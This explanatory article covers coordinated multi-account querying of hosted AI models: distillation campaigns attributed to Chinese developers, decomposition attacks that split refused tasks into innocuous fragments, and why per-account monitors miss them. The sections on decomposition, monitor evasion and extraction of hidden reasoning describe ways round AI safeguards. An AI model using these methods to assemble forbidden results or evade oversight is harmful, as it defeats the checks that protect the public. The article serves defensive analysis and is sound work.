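# Extraction and misuse of AI models through many coordinated accounts

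## What pooled querying is and why it gets past ordinary safeguards

Most people use large AI models as hosted services, which run on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company and are reached over the internet. Pooled querying means sending queries to a hosted model through many accounts and combining the answers. A company can use it to copy a competitor's model. Others use it to find out what a model refuses to do, or to assemble a harmful result from pieces that each look innocent. It works because the safeguards on hosted models mostly judge one request, conversation or account at a time, and the harm may not be visible in any one of them.

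### What the provider sees in one request

A request arrives as text, along with records of the account, its payment method, the network address and the time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report on three campaigns to copy its Claude models, lists IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the evidence that linked accounts to one another.

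How much information about a query reaches the developer depends on the query's route. Users reach a model through the serving layer, which consists of the developer's own interface, cloud platforms, aggregators that offer many companies' models through one connection, and hosts of open models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes aggregators that automatically obscure their users' metadata. A developer receiving queries through such an aggregator may have little to go on besides the text.

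The provider can refuse a request before the model writes anything. It can also check the answer, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback. The service must either hold back the whole text until the check finishes, which delays the first word for everyone, or stream the opening and be unable to recall it if the check then fails. The provider can also slow an account with a rate limit (a cap on requests per minute or per day) or ban it. All of these measures apply to a request or an account, and accounts are replaceable. In the networks that Anthropic tracked, a new account replaced each one that the company banned.

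### Three accounts, one person or three

A provider wants to stop a coalition, meaning the person or group that receives and combines the answers, however many accounts that takes. But the provider can observe only which accounts are linkable, meaning that payment, network, timing or other data connect them. These groupings may not match. One coalition may hold dozens of accounts with no visible connection, while accounts that look linked may belong to strangers who share an office network or buy access from the same proxy network, a reseller that hides who is asking by passing customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls.

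Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of information, each of which also has ordinary uses. On the same afternoon, three accounts with different cards, different addresses and no shared history each ask for one piece. One person may control all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers may each have wanted only the piece they asked for. The service can't see whether anyone combines the answers on their own computer. The texts, the accounts and the order of arrival are identical in both cases, so any rule the service applies to them will produce the same decisions.

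If the service refused C to everyone once anyone had received A and B, it would stop the lone attacker but also turn away the third stranger. On a busy service, people will have asked for A and B long before most requests for C arrive, so the rule would effectively refuse C altogether. The third stranger's question is a matched benign request, meaning an innocent user's request for the same thing that an attacker needs as one fragment. Sun and colleagues prove that where the accounts leave no linking trace, no further analysis of the requests can reveal who pools the answers.

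In computer security, one actor posing as many is called a Sybil attack. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers cooperate without a central operator. Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from the identities it presents to others. The paper shows that an entity can always present several identities unless a trusted authority vouches that each entity has only one, except under conditions that no large system meets. Tests that require newcomers to use resources offer limited protection, because a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest one can pass as ρ participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, it can reuse the same resources to create an unlimited number of identities.

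Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a hosted AI service has an operator who could act as the authority and demand proof of identity. But checking that an account has a valid means of payment does not show whether its owner has other accounts, and stronger checks reduce honest users' privacy and prevent some of them from using the service.

### Stateless and stateful monitors

A stateless monitor judges only the current request or conversation, while a stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and judges them together. Most language-model services rely on stateless monitors, according to Sun and colleagues, and these are enough when a request is harmful on its face.

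Checking each request separately is not enough to stop a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a task that the model would refuse into requests that the service allows, then combines the answers. To isolate this failure, Sun and colleagues built a test set that included a task only if the service refused it when asked directly, the attacker's own weaker model could not complete it unaided, and every fragment got through when sent alone. A better classifier would not fix the problem, because other people send the same fragments for good reasons and nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs. The service can only answer all of them or refuse all of them.

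*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) measured the gap for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with tools. The stateless monitor was a language model that scored one conversation at a time. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of sessions, it caught essentially every attack that stayed inside one conversation. When the same kind of attack was spread across separate conversations, as if from separate accounts, the monitor caught it about 20% of the time at modest false-alarm rates. The tasks came from a security benchmark and the monitor was a small model, so the exact figure will not carry over to other services. Detection should still fall on those services, because a stateless monitor never evaluates the related conversations together.

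Spreading queries across accounts can also hide attempts to copy a model. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, planted 50 simulated copying accounts among about a million real chat messages. Each account sent only as many queries as a typical user did that week, and monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught essentially none of these campaigns.

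Keeping a record solves the problem when the service can identify which requests belong together. It records A and B under one party and refuses that party C. An attack gets through if the monitor splits it over several records, because each record looks harmless, and merging strangers into one record makes them look like an attacker and lose service. Designers have tried keeping one record per conversation, one per set of linkable accounts, and options in between. Brown and colleagues group requests across all accounts by similarity of content, which removes the need to link accounts but works only as long as the fragments of an attack resemble one another.

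The usual measure of wrongful refusals is the false positive rate, the share of innocent requests or accounts that a safeguard flags or blocks. It needs to be read together with the attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful tasks that the attacker completes, because a service that refuses everyone has an attack success rate of zero.

Even a small false positive rate produces many wrong flags on a large service. If a service had a million innocent accounts and a hundred hostile ones, a monitor that flagged all the hostile accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones would raise 1,100 flags, and 1,000 of them would be wrong. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim, from October 2026, that its new defences against copying have a false positive rate below 0.1%. The effect of such a rate on customers depends a good deal on whether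 it is measured per request, per conversation or per account.

An overall rate can also hide who bears the cost. Sun and colleagues therefore count matched benign requests apart from all other innocent traffic. If π is the share of innocent requests that are matched, *m* the rate at which the monitor blocks those and *b* the rate at which it blocks the rest, then

overall rate = π*m* + (1 − π)*b*.

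If one innocent request in a hundred is matched, and a monitor blocks half of those and nothing else, it blocks 0.5% of innocent requests overall. Programmers and researchers whose ordinary work falls in the matched group would have half their requests blocked, even though the overall rate sounds tolerable.

### Copying, probing and assembling

The three uses of pooled querying all exploit this weakness, but they leave very different amounts of evidence behind.

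| | Copying the model's abilities | Learning what the model refuses | Assembling a forbidden result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries needed | Up to millions: over 16 million exchanges across the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed | Varies widely: over 100,000 attempts in a test by Brown and colleagues | A handful: two to six in the test tasks of Sun and colleagues |
| Likely actor | A competing AI developer | Anyone preparing to get past a safeguard, and also legitimate testers | Someone with one particular harmful aim, such as a cyberattack |
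| Harm | Loss of the developer's investment; a capable model without the original's safeguards | Indirect: the knowledge makes later attacks succeed | Direct: the result itself |
| Evidence across accounts | Large volume on a few narrow subjects | Variants of the same attempt | Often very little |

Copying relies on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the first model the student and the second the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling another developer's model is also legitimate if the owner permits it, but otherwise it is disputed or forbidden. The most sought-after material is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Providers often withhold it from users because it contains information that the answer leaves out.

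Apart from the commercial loss, OpenAI worries that a student model can pick up a skill without the teacher's safeguards. Someone could distil a model's cybersecurity ability, then use the student for attacks that the teacher would have refused to help with. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese AI companies of distillation. The accusers, American developers and their government, have their own interests in the matter, but they also hold the account records.

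A copying campaign can send a large volume of requests without any single account sending many. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports a two-day burst of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each, which is too few to trigger any sensible per-account limit. Such campaigns stand out because their requests are so similar. Anthropic quotes a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send it once, but the company saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

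Accounts can also send similar queries for harmless reasons. When Khilar simulated harmless groups of 3 or 10 accounts running a standard set of mathematics questions, as a customer might do to compare models, the detector raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as it did for copying.

Probing for refusals works because the sender learns something about what the provider allows from every decision to allow or block a request. Sun and colleagues note that this feedback is one-sided. The attacker learns what passes, but the provider cannot tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an unrelated user. An attacker with many accounts can also tolerate bans, because each ban removes only one account and the attacker keeps what they learned through it.

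Pooled querying doesn't require a fixed number of queries. Brown and colleagues had six testers attack their monitor for two months, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. The testers were invited and could see the monitor's internal scores, so the count is better evidence of how much a few determined people will do than of how many queries an attack requires. They also tended to reuse variants of an attempt under new IDs, which a monitor that looks across accounts can detect.

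Counting requests is a poor way to catch someone assembling a forbidden result from pieces, because the work can take so few requests. The 91 test tasks of Sun and colleagues needed 365 pieces in total, about four per task. Real projects may well need more, but four requests from four accounts make no visible difference to the traffic of a large service. The warning signs that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for include new accounts that go straight to maximum use, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and throughput on the scale of a large company. These are reasonable signs of someone copying a model, but a person who needs only four answers would show none of them.

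Late discovery also helps the provider much less in this case. A copying campaign runs for weeks or months, and a provider that finds it halfway through can still withhold the other half of the training data. Anthropic says it detected one of the three campaigns it reported before the company behind it released the model it was training. When an attacker is assembling a result from separate answers, the provider can stop them by withholding any one necessary piece, but it has to do so before the last piece goes out. By then it may have seen only two or three unremarkable questions from people with no apparent connection.

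## Campaigns disclosed since 2024 and how they obtained access

Most of what the public knows about large copying campaigns comes from the American companies that own the targeted models, and from the US government. OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in early 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had told the Financial Times it had evidence of distillation, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked suspicious accounts. A year later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made more detailed disclosures within eleven days.

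### Three disclosures in February 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Google's Gemini model. Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning trace, and the senders tried to make it write out the full trace. The questions covered a wide variety of tasks, which suggested to Google that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the traces.

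Google does not name a company or country behind this campaign, though it says it has seen copying attempts by researchers and private companies around the world. It also does not say how many accounts were used, and Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the activity as one adversarial session. The case shows that people try to copy models by asking them many questions, but it is not evidence that they pooled queries from many accounts.

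On the same day, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the letter, which Computer Weekly quotes in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and said that Chinese companies got around its controls through third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code for accessing American models.

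OpenAI said the copiers had moved on from extracting reasoning traces to multi-stage pipelines, in which they generated synthetic data, cleaned it in bulk and used it to teach a model which answers people prefer. In a passage that The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes, the company says it does not allow its outputs to be used to build "imitation frontier AI models". Whether a customer's distillation counts as theft therefore depends on the seller's terms and on the customer's purpose, which the seller can't see in the requests.

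Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most specific of the three disclosures. Of the 16 million exchanges it reported, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot targeted a broader range of capabilities, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

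DeepSeek's campaign made up about 1% of the total exchanges, but its requests were unusual. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as the reward signal when training its own model. Others asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. A grade and a finished program differ in value to the company collecting them, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each company gained.

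MiniMax's campaign was the one that Anthropic caught while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The speed suggests that the campaign's operators wanted the newest abilities and had built a system that could change targets quickly, although many ordinary customers also switch on release day.

### The government's accusations

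In April 2026 the White House took up the companies' complaint in a memo by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a passage quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, and techniques to make models reveal proprietary information. He also argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting and blocking the campaigns.

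In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said that variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok had been targets, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. They also claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

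For each company they discuss, the agencies say which models it copied and what for:

- DeepSeek sought reasoning and specialised skills, such as legal work and creative writing, for its R1 and V3 models. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.
- Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.
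- Alibaba drew on Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering and customer service dialogue, among other things.
- MiniMax distilled reasoning and coding from several Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model. It also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.
- StepFun took data from a range of Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model.
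- Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens by the middle of 2026, from models that included GPT-5.5.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The oldest Claude model on the list, 3.7, came out about a month after R1. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions, but their dates are still wrong for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

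The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model's weights in 2025 under a licence that lets others build on it, so anyone can run it on their own machines without an OpenAI account. MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software, which may have broken Anthropic's terms but is not the same as training a model on Claude's output. These examples don't refute the main accusation, but they show that the advisory's lists mix different kinds of activity, so a model's inclusion doesn't prove that it was illicitly copied.

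### The autumn disclosures

Anthropic published a second set of figures in September, in a report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. The report described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. ThePrint reports that the largest belonged to Alibaba, to which Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. That total is about nine times the combined volume of the three campaigns in the February post. The Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, and Anthropic counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

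Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since Anthropic had spent the months in between building tools for it. The mix of work also affects the number of exchanges, because an agent that writes software can use dozens on one task, while a person asking a question would use one.

In the same report, Anthropic made a new kind of accusation against Moonshot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic said Moonshot had silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if Kimi had written them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests this way in one ten-day period, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot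 in all.

Relaying would have given Moonshot's customers better answers and left Moonshot with real people's questions paired with Claude's replies, which are good training material. It is also harder to spot than the February campaigns, which Anthropic identified by their repetitive prompts and their concentration on a few subjects. Relayed requests come from a chatbot's real customers, so they are as varied as the requests any other chatbot receives.

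On 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. The burst from more than 4,000 users that The Tribune reported came on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI then connected the activity to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July.

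Reports differ on how the count reached 15,000. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had climbed to 15,000 by 28 July, which suggests the campaign nearly quadrupled in three days. The Tribune reports that OpenAI found the larger cluster by investigating further. The difference matters to defenders because, if The Tribune is right, about 11,000 of the accounts may have been there all along without standing out in the traffic that first raised suspicion.

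On 20 November, OpenAI said it had detected several unauthorised campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The pace had increased significantly over the summer. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. The account figures count OpenAI's own enforcement decisions, so they include any accounts it banned or restricted by mistake.

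### How thinly the requests were spread

When a disclosure gives both the volume sent and the number of accounts, dividing the first by the second gives a rough average per account.

| Activity | Reported by | Volume | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Anthropic | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 | About 700 over the whole period |
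| Moonshot alone, in the same disclosure | Anthropic | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds | At least 3,400 over the whole period |
| Alibaba, at its peak | ThePrint | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day | More than 3,500 | About 850 a day |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | Tom's Hardware | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | 5,380 | About 55 in ten days |
| Extraction of OpenAI's protected reasoning | The Tribune | 16,000 requests in two days | More than 4,000 | Fewer than 4 in two days |

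Some accounts must have sent far more requests than these averages, and the Alibaba figure assumes that all 3,500 accounts were active on the busiest day. Still, the rows differ enough to be informative. An account sending 850 requests a day is busy, though a programmer running coding agents all day might come close. An account sending five or six a day looks like a light chatbot user.

Anthropic's disclosures describe Moonshot using a few hundred accounts heavily and, later, thousands of accounts lightly. The two figures are hard to compare because they cover different activities over different lengths of time, and the relayed requests came from customers who would each have asked only a few questions anyway. Moonshot may still have learned to spread its requests more thinly.

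### The market for access

Copying at this scale needs a steady supply of accounts, which the accused companies can't simply open because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The restriction applies to everyone in China, so the people selling access there serve a much larger market than AI developers alone.

Anthropic says the developers bought access through proxy networks, which it calls "hydra clusters". These networks send some requests directly to Anthropic and others through cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. According to Just Security, the network operators replaced banned accounts within hours.

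A provider that links 20,000 accounts in a proxy network to one operator has identified the reseller, but not the group behind any particular request. If it bans the whole network, ordinary customers lose access along with the developer copying the model, who can go to another reseller. If it merges all the accounts into one record and looks for copying, unrelated requests will make the pattern harder to detect.

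The number of accounts in a disclosure therefore only roughly indicates how many a developer controlled. Anthropic doesn't explain how the 20,000 accounts in that one network relate to the 24,000 it attributes to the three campaigns. If most of the 24,000 belonged to the reseller, the developers may never have opened an account themselves or known how many carried their traffic.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". According to the agencies, Chinese developers use these to get around regional restrictions and safeguards and to make their requests hard to trace. They also send requests directly to the American companies, through cloud providers and through aggregators. When a provider blocks one of these routes, the developers' systems automatically move the traffic to another. They also test the quality of the answers to find out whether a provider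 has begun tampering with them.

Transfer stations exist to carry traffic that the model's owner has prohibited, whereas an aggregator can be an ordinary business that has the developers' permission and may obscure its users' metadata simply because of how its product works. A developer that finds copying traffic coming from such an aggregator can ask it for help with enforcement. OpenAI seems to have done this in July, when, according to Tom's Hardware, it worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through their services.

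Chinese developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams, which the agencies present mainly as a way of saving money. A subscription has a fixed price up to a usage cap, so several people sharing one get more for the fee. If the provider monitors activity by account, the work of several people looks like that of one very busy customer. A proxy network has the opposite effect, since it makes one party look like many customers.

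People who buy from a reseller also take risks. The operator can read and keep every question and answer, because they all pass through its machines. The provider can ban the account behind the service at any time. Buyers also can't be sure which model they are getting. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the sellers of Xanthorox, a service for criminals, claimed to have built their own model, but the service ran on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. If Anthropic is right, customers of Moonshot, an established company, faced a similar problem when they thought they were writing to Kimi but Moonshot was passing their messages to an American competitor through false accounts.

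### Stolen credentials

People can also steal access instead of buying it. Software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a secret string of characters that the provider issues to a paying customer. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests in that customer's name, and the provider bills the customer for them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands payment not to publish it. During several break-ins, they took their victims' AI API keys from the victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity service, and one of them continued building a shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic also mentions a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys in attacks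 on several victims.

In a related case, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, and in 2025 it named individual defendants. Microsoft alleges that the group used customers' exposed credentials to get into accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's own, and resold the access to others, who used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Like a proxy network, the group gave buyers access without their needing accounts or having to steal anything themselves.

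Stolen accounts defeat some of the defences that work against fraudulent ones. The real customer has already passed any required identity check, has a payment history, and may have been sending requests for years. Keys stolen from three victims have nothing in common that would link them, and banning an account cuts off the victim. But stolen keys are harder to obtain in large numbers than accounts bought in bulk, and each has an owner with a reason to notice an unexpected bill. Three weeks is a long time for nobody to act on such a bill, but it is short compared with the three months of Alibaba's alleged campaign.

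The thieves in both cases wanted a model's help with other crimes. Stolen keys would be less useful to a developer collecting millions of answers, because the volume would show up on the victim's bill. They would be more useful to someone who needs only a few answers and wants to get them through unconnected accounts with respectable histories.

### How far the evidence goes

Each of these accusations combines several claims, and the evidence gets weaker from one to the next. The providers are in the best position to know that large groups of accounts were fraudulent and acted together, because they hold the records. Identifying the company behind the accounts takes more inference. Showing that the company then trained a model on the answers would ideally take evidence from inside the company. Showing that the model owes much of its ability to those answers would require knowing how capable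 it would have been without them.

In February, Anthropic partly explained how it identified the companies. It said that request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure indicators, and checked the timing of the activity against the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

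Metadata that points to a named employee is strong evidence if it is genuine. It is much stronger than timing, because a busy company's product plans will coincide with many things. Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the names, so outsiders have to trust that the evidence exists, though they can judge whether it is the right kind.

OpenAI disclosed less. It said it couldn't tell whether all the operators in July were one actor, and it attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, which leaves open whether the company directed them. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". That reason is fair, because operators who learned what gave them away could change it, but without the evidence nobody outside OpenAI can check the attribution.

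Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI described the 16,000 requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful". The company didn't say what share of them yielded reasoning traces, which models the operators had targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

Outsiders have confirmed only the weakness that the operators tried to exploit. Independent researchers reported related flaws to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their attacks no longer worked after the companies had acknowledged the report. Because the researchers ran their tests in early July, when OpenAI also saw the first low-volume activity, the use of such a technique can't by itself identify a competitor. OpenAI must have had other evidence, presumably account or network data.

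Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all named Moonshot and DeepSeek, but their findings may not be independent, because they share information. Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI also shares indicators with other providers. If the others looked at Moonshot because of one company's records, or if the agencies took some of their findings from those records, the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but the problems with their dates suggest that nobody checked all the material against public release records.

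All of the accusers have something to gain. Ars Technica remarked that Google presents itself in its report as both victim and hero, which the publication considers normal when companies assess threats to their own products. Anthropic used its February post to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. In its view, Chinese progress depends in significant part on copied abilities, and so doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. That argument relies on a claim about how much the copied answers contributed. This claim has the least public support, and the existence of thousands of false accounts doesn't establish it.

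### The replies

China's government has rejected the accusations twice. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the April memo "pure slander". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on 9 September, after the joint advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique.

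The accusers accept the ministry's point about the technique, but object to the lack of permission and the use of false accounts. The ministry's point about the facts is more serious, because the accusers have published totals and conclusions but not the underlying records. This makes their claims hard to verify and hard for an innocent company to disprove.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Two months later the NSA, CISA and FBI stated as fact that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The two accounts conflict unless Moonshot meant only that K3 was not mainly a distilled copy. OpenAI's disclosure doesn't resolve the conflict, because it concerns OpenAI's models, not Claude. The requests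 it describes were also sent in the last week of July, probably too late to be used in training K3, which people were already arguing about that month.

A lawsuit could make some of the evidence public, since a court would let the accused company examine it. Anthropic had announced no suits against the three companies when it accused them in February (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

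Many commentators care less about whether the accusations are true than about who is making them. Engadget responded to the first claims about DeepSeek with an article titled *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. American developers trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg puts that at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Computer Weekly reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and that OpenAI faces twelve copyright cases in New York.

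Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted text is fair use because it transforms the material and does not prevent the sale of the original works. Under that argument, Anthropic can condemn a company that distils Claude to build a rival without contradicting itself, because the company is trying to win the same customers. Writers might reply that models that produce articles and stories on demand compete with them too.

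Anthropic also argued, in its dispute with the music publishers, that it could not have licensed enough text to train a model like Claude "at any price". The Chinese developers could say much the same about Claude's answers, because Anthropic refuses to sell to them. If the lack of a licence excuses Anthropic for taking the text, Anthropic would have to explain why it doesn't excuse the developers for taking the answers. It could reply that the developers used false accounts to deceive it about who they were, but some of its own material allegedly came from pirated copies.

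This objection affects how much sympathy the American companies deserve and what a court or legislature should do for them, but not whether the accounts were fraudulent or who controlled them. The safety concern also remains, because a copied model without safeguards is equally dangerous whatever its original was trained on. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed materially from the Chinese companies' approach, and none had replied by publication.

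## Copying a model from its answers, and making the answers less useful for it

A company that has collected millions of answers still has to train a model on them. How well that training works determines how much harm the campaigns do and which parts of an answer a provider most needs to protect.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The student is usually a model already trained on a large amount of general text. Its developer writes questions on subjects where the student needs to improve, sends them to the teacher, throws out bad or duplicate answers, and trains the student on the rest.

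A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the service draws the next token from that distribution. A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities trains the student to match them. Let *c*ₜ be everything written before position *t* (the question and the answer so far), *P* the teacher's probabilities and *Q* the student's. Training then tries to minimise

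loss = Σₜ KL( *P*(· | *c*ₜ) ‖ *Q*(· | *c*ₜ) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two are equal. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) popularised this kind of training. The probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone. A teacher asked for the capital of Australia might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and "banana" almost 0%, so a single example teaches the student both the right answer and which wrong answers are more plausible.

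Most copiers see only the text. They treat each token *y*ₜ that the teacher wrote as the correct one and train the student to find it more likely:

loss = −Σₜ log *Q*(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ).

If the answers are sampled from the teacher's own distribution, the average of this second loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. Training on the text and training on the probabilities therefore have the same ideal result. The text is a noisy sample of the probabilities, but a copier can make up for the noise by collecting more text. Hiding the probabilities means that copying takes more queries, which is a modest obstacle to someone with thousands of accounts.

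### Why reasoning and grades are worth more than answers

A student model trained only on the final answer to a hard mathematics problem, which may be a single number, learns almost nothing about how to find it. The reasoning trace for the same problem can run to thousands of tokens, and each token is an example of what to do next given the work so far, including how to notice and fix a mistake. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, describes traces as a prime target.

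A teacher model's reasoning traces may be valuable partly because of their form. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites earlier work by Lippmann and Yang, who found that student models improved more when trained on artificial answers with one uniform layout than on a stronger model's original reasoning. A student that learns to set out its work in a helpful order may be using abilities it already had more effectively. If so, a copier could get some of the benefit without the teacher's traces.

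Grades are useful at a later stage, when the developer trains the student by reinforcement learning. The student writes its own answers, the teacher grades them, and training adjusts the student to raise its average grade. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, which a collection of perfect answers can't provide.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that harder tasks need a more capable grader. Almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very good one to judge whether someone has converted a large program to another programming language and kept every feature working. CNAS lists grading as one of four uses of a teacher model, and hiding the teacher's reasoning directly obstructs only one of the four.

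| Use of the teacher | What the copier collects | Does hiding the reasoning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing synthetic data | New tasks and their solutions | No, though the solutions teach less |
| Extracting reasoning | The working behind each answer | Yes, as long as it stays hidden |
| Cleaning data | Decisions about which examples to drop or correct | No |
| Grading | Scores for the student's own attempts | No |

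Protecting reasoning traces would not have affected DeepSeek's alleged grading requests, because a grade is useful even without an explanation.

### Earlier attempts at copying

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that outsiders could copy simple hosted models almost perfectly. The services in the study returned a confidence score with each prediction. A logistic regression model, for example, has *n* + 1 unknown numbers: a weight for each of its *n* inputs, and a constant. Each confidence score gives one equation in those unknowns, so *n* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them all.

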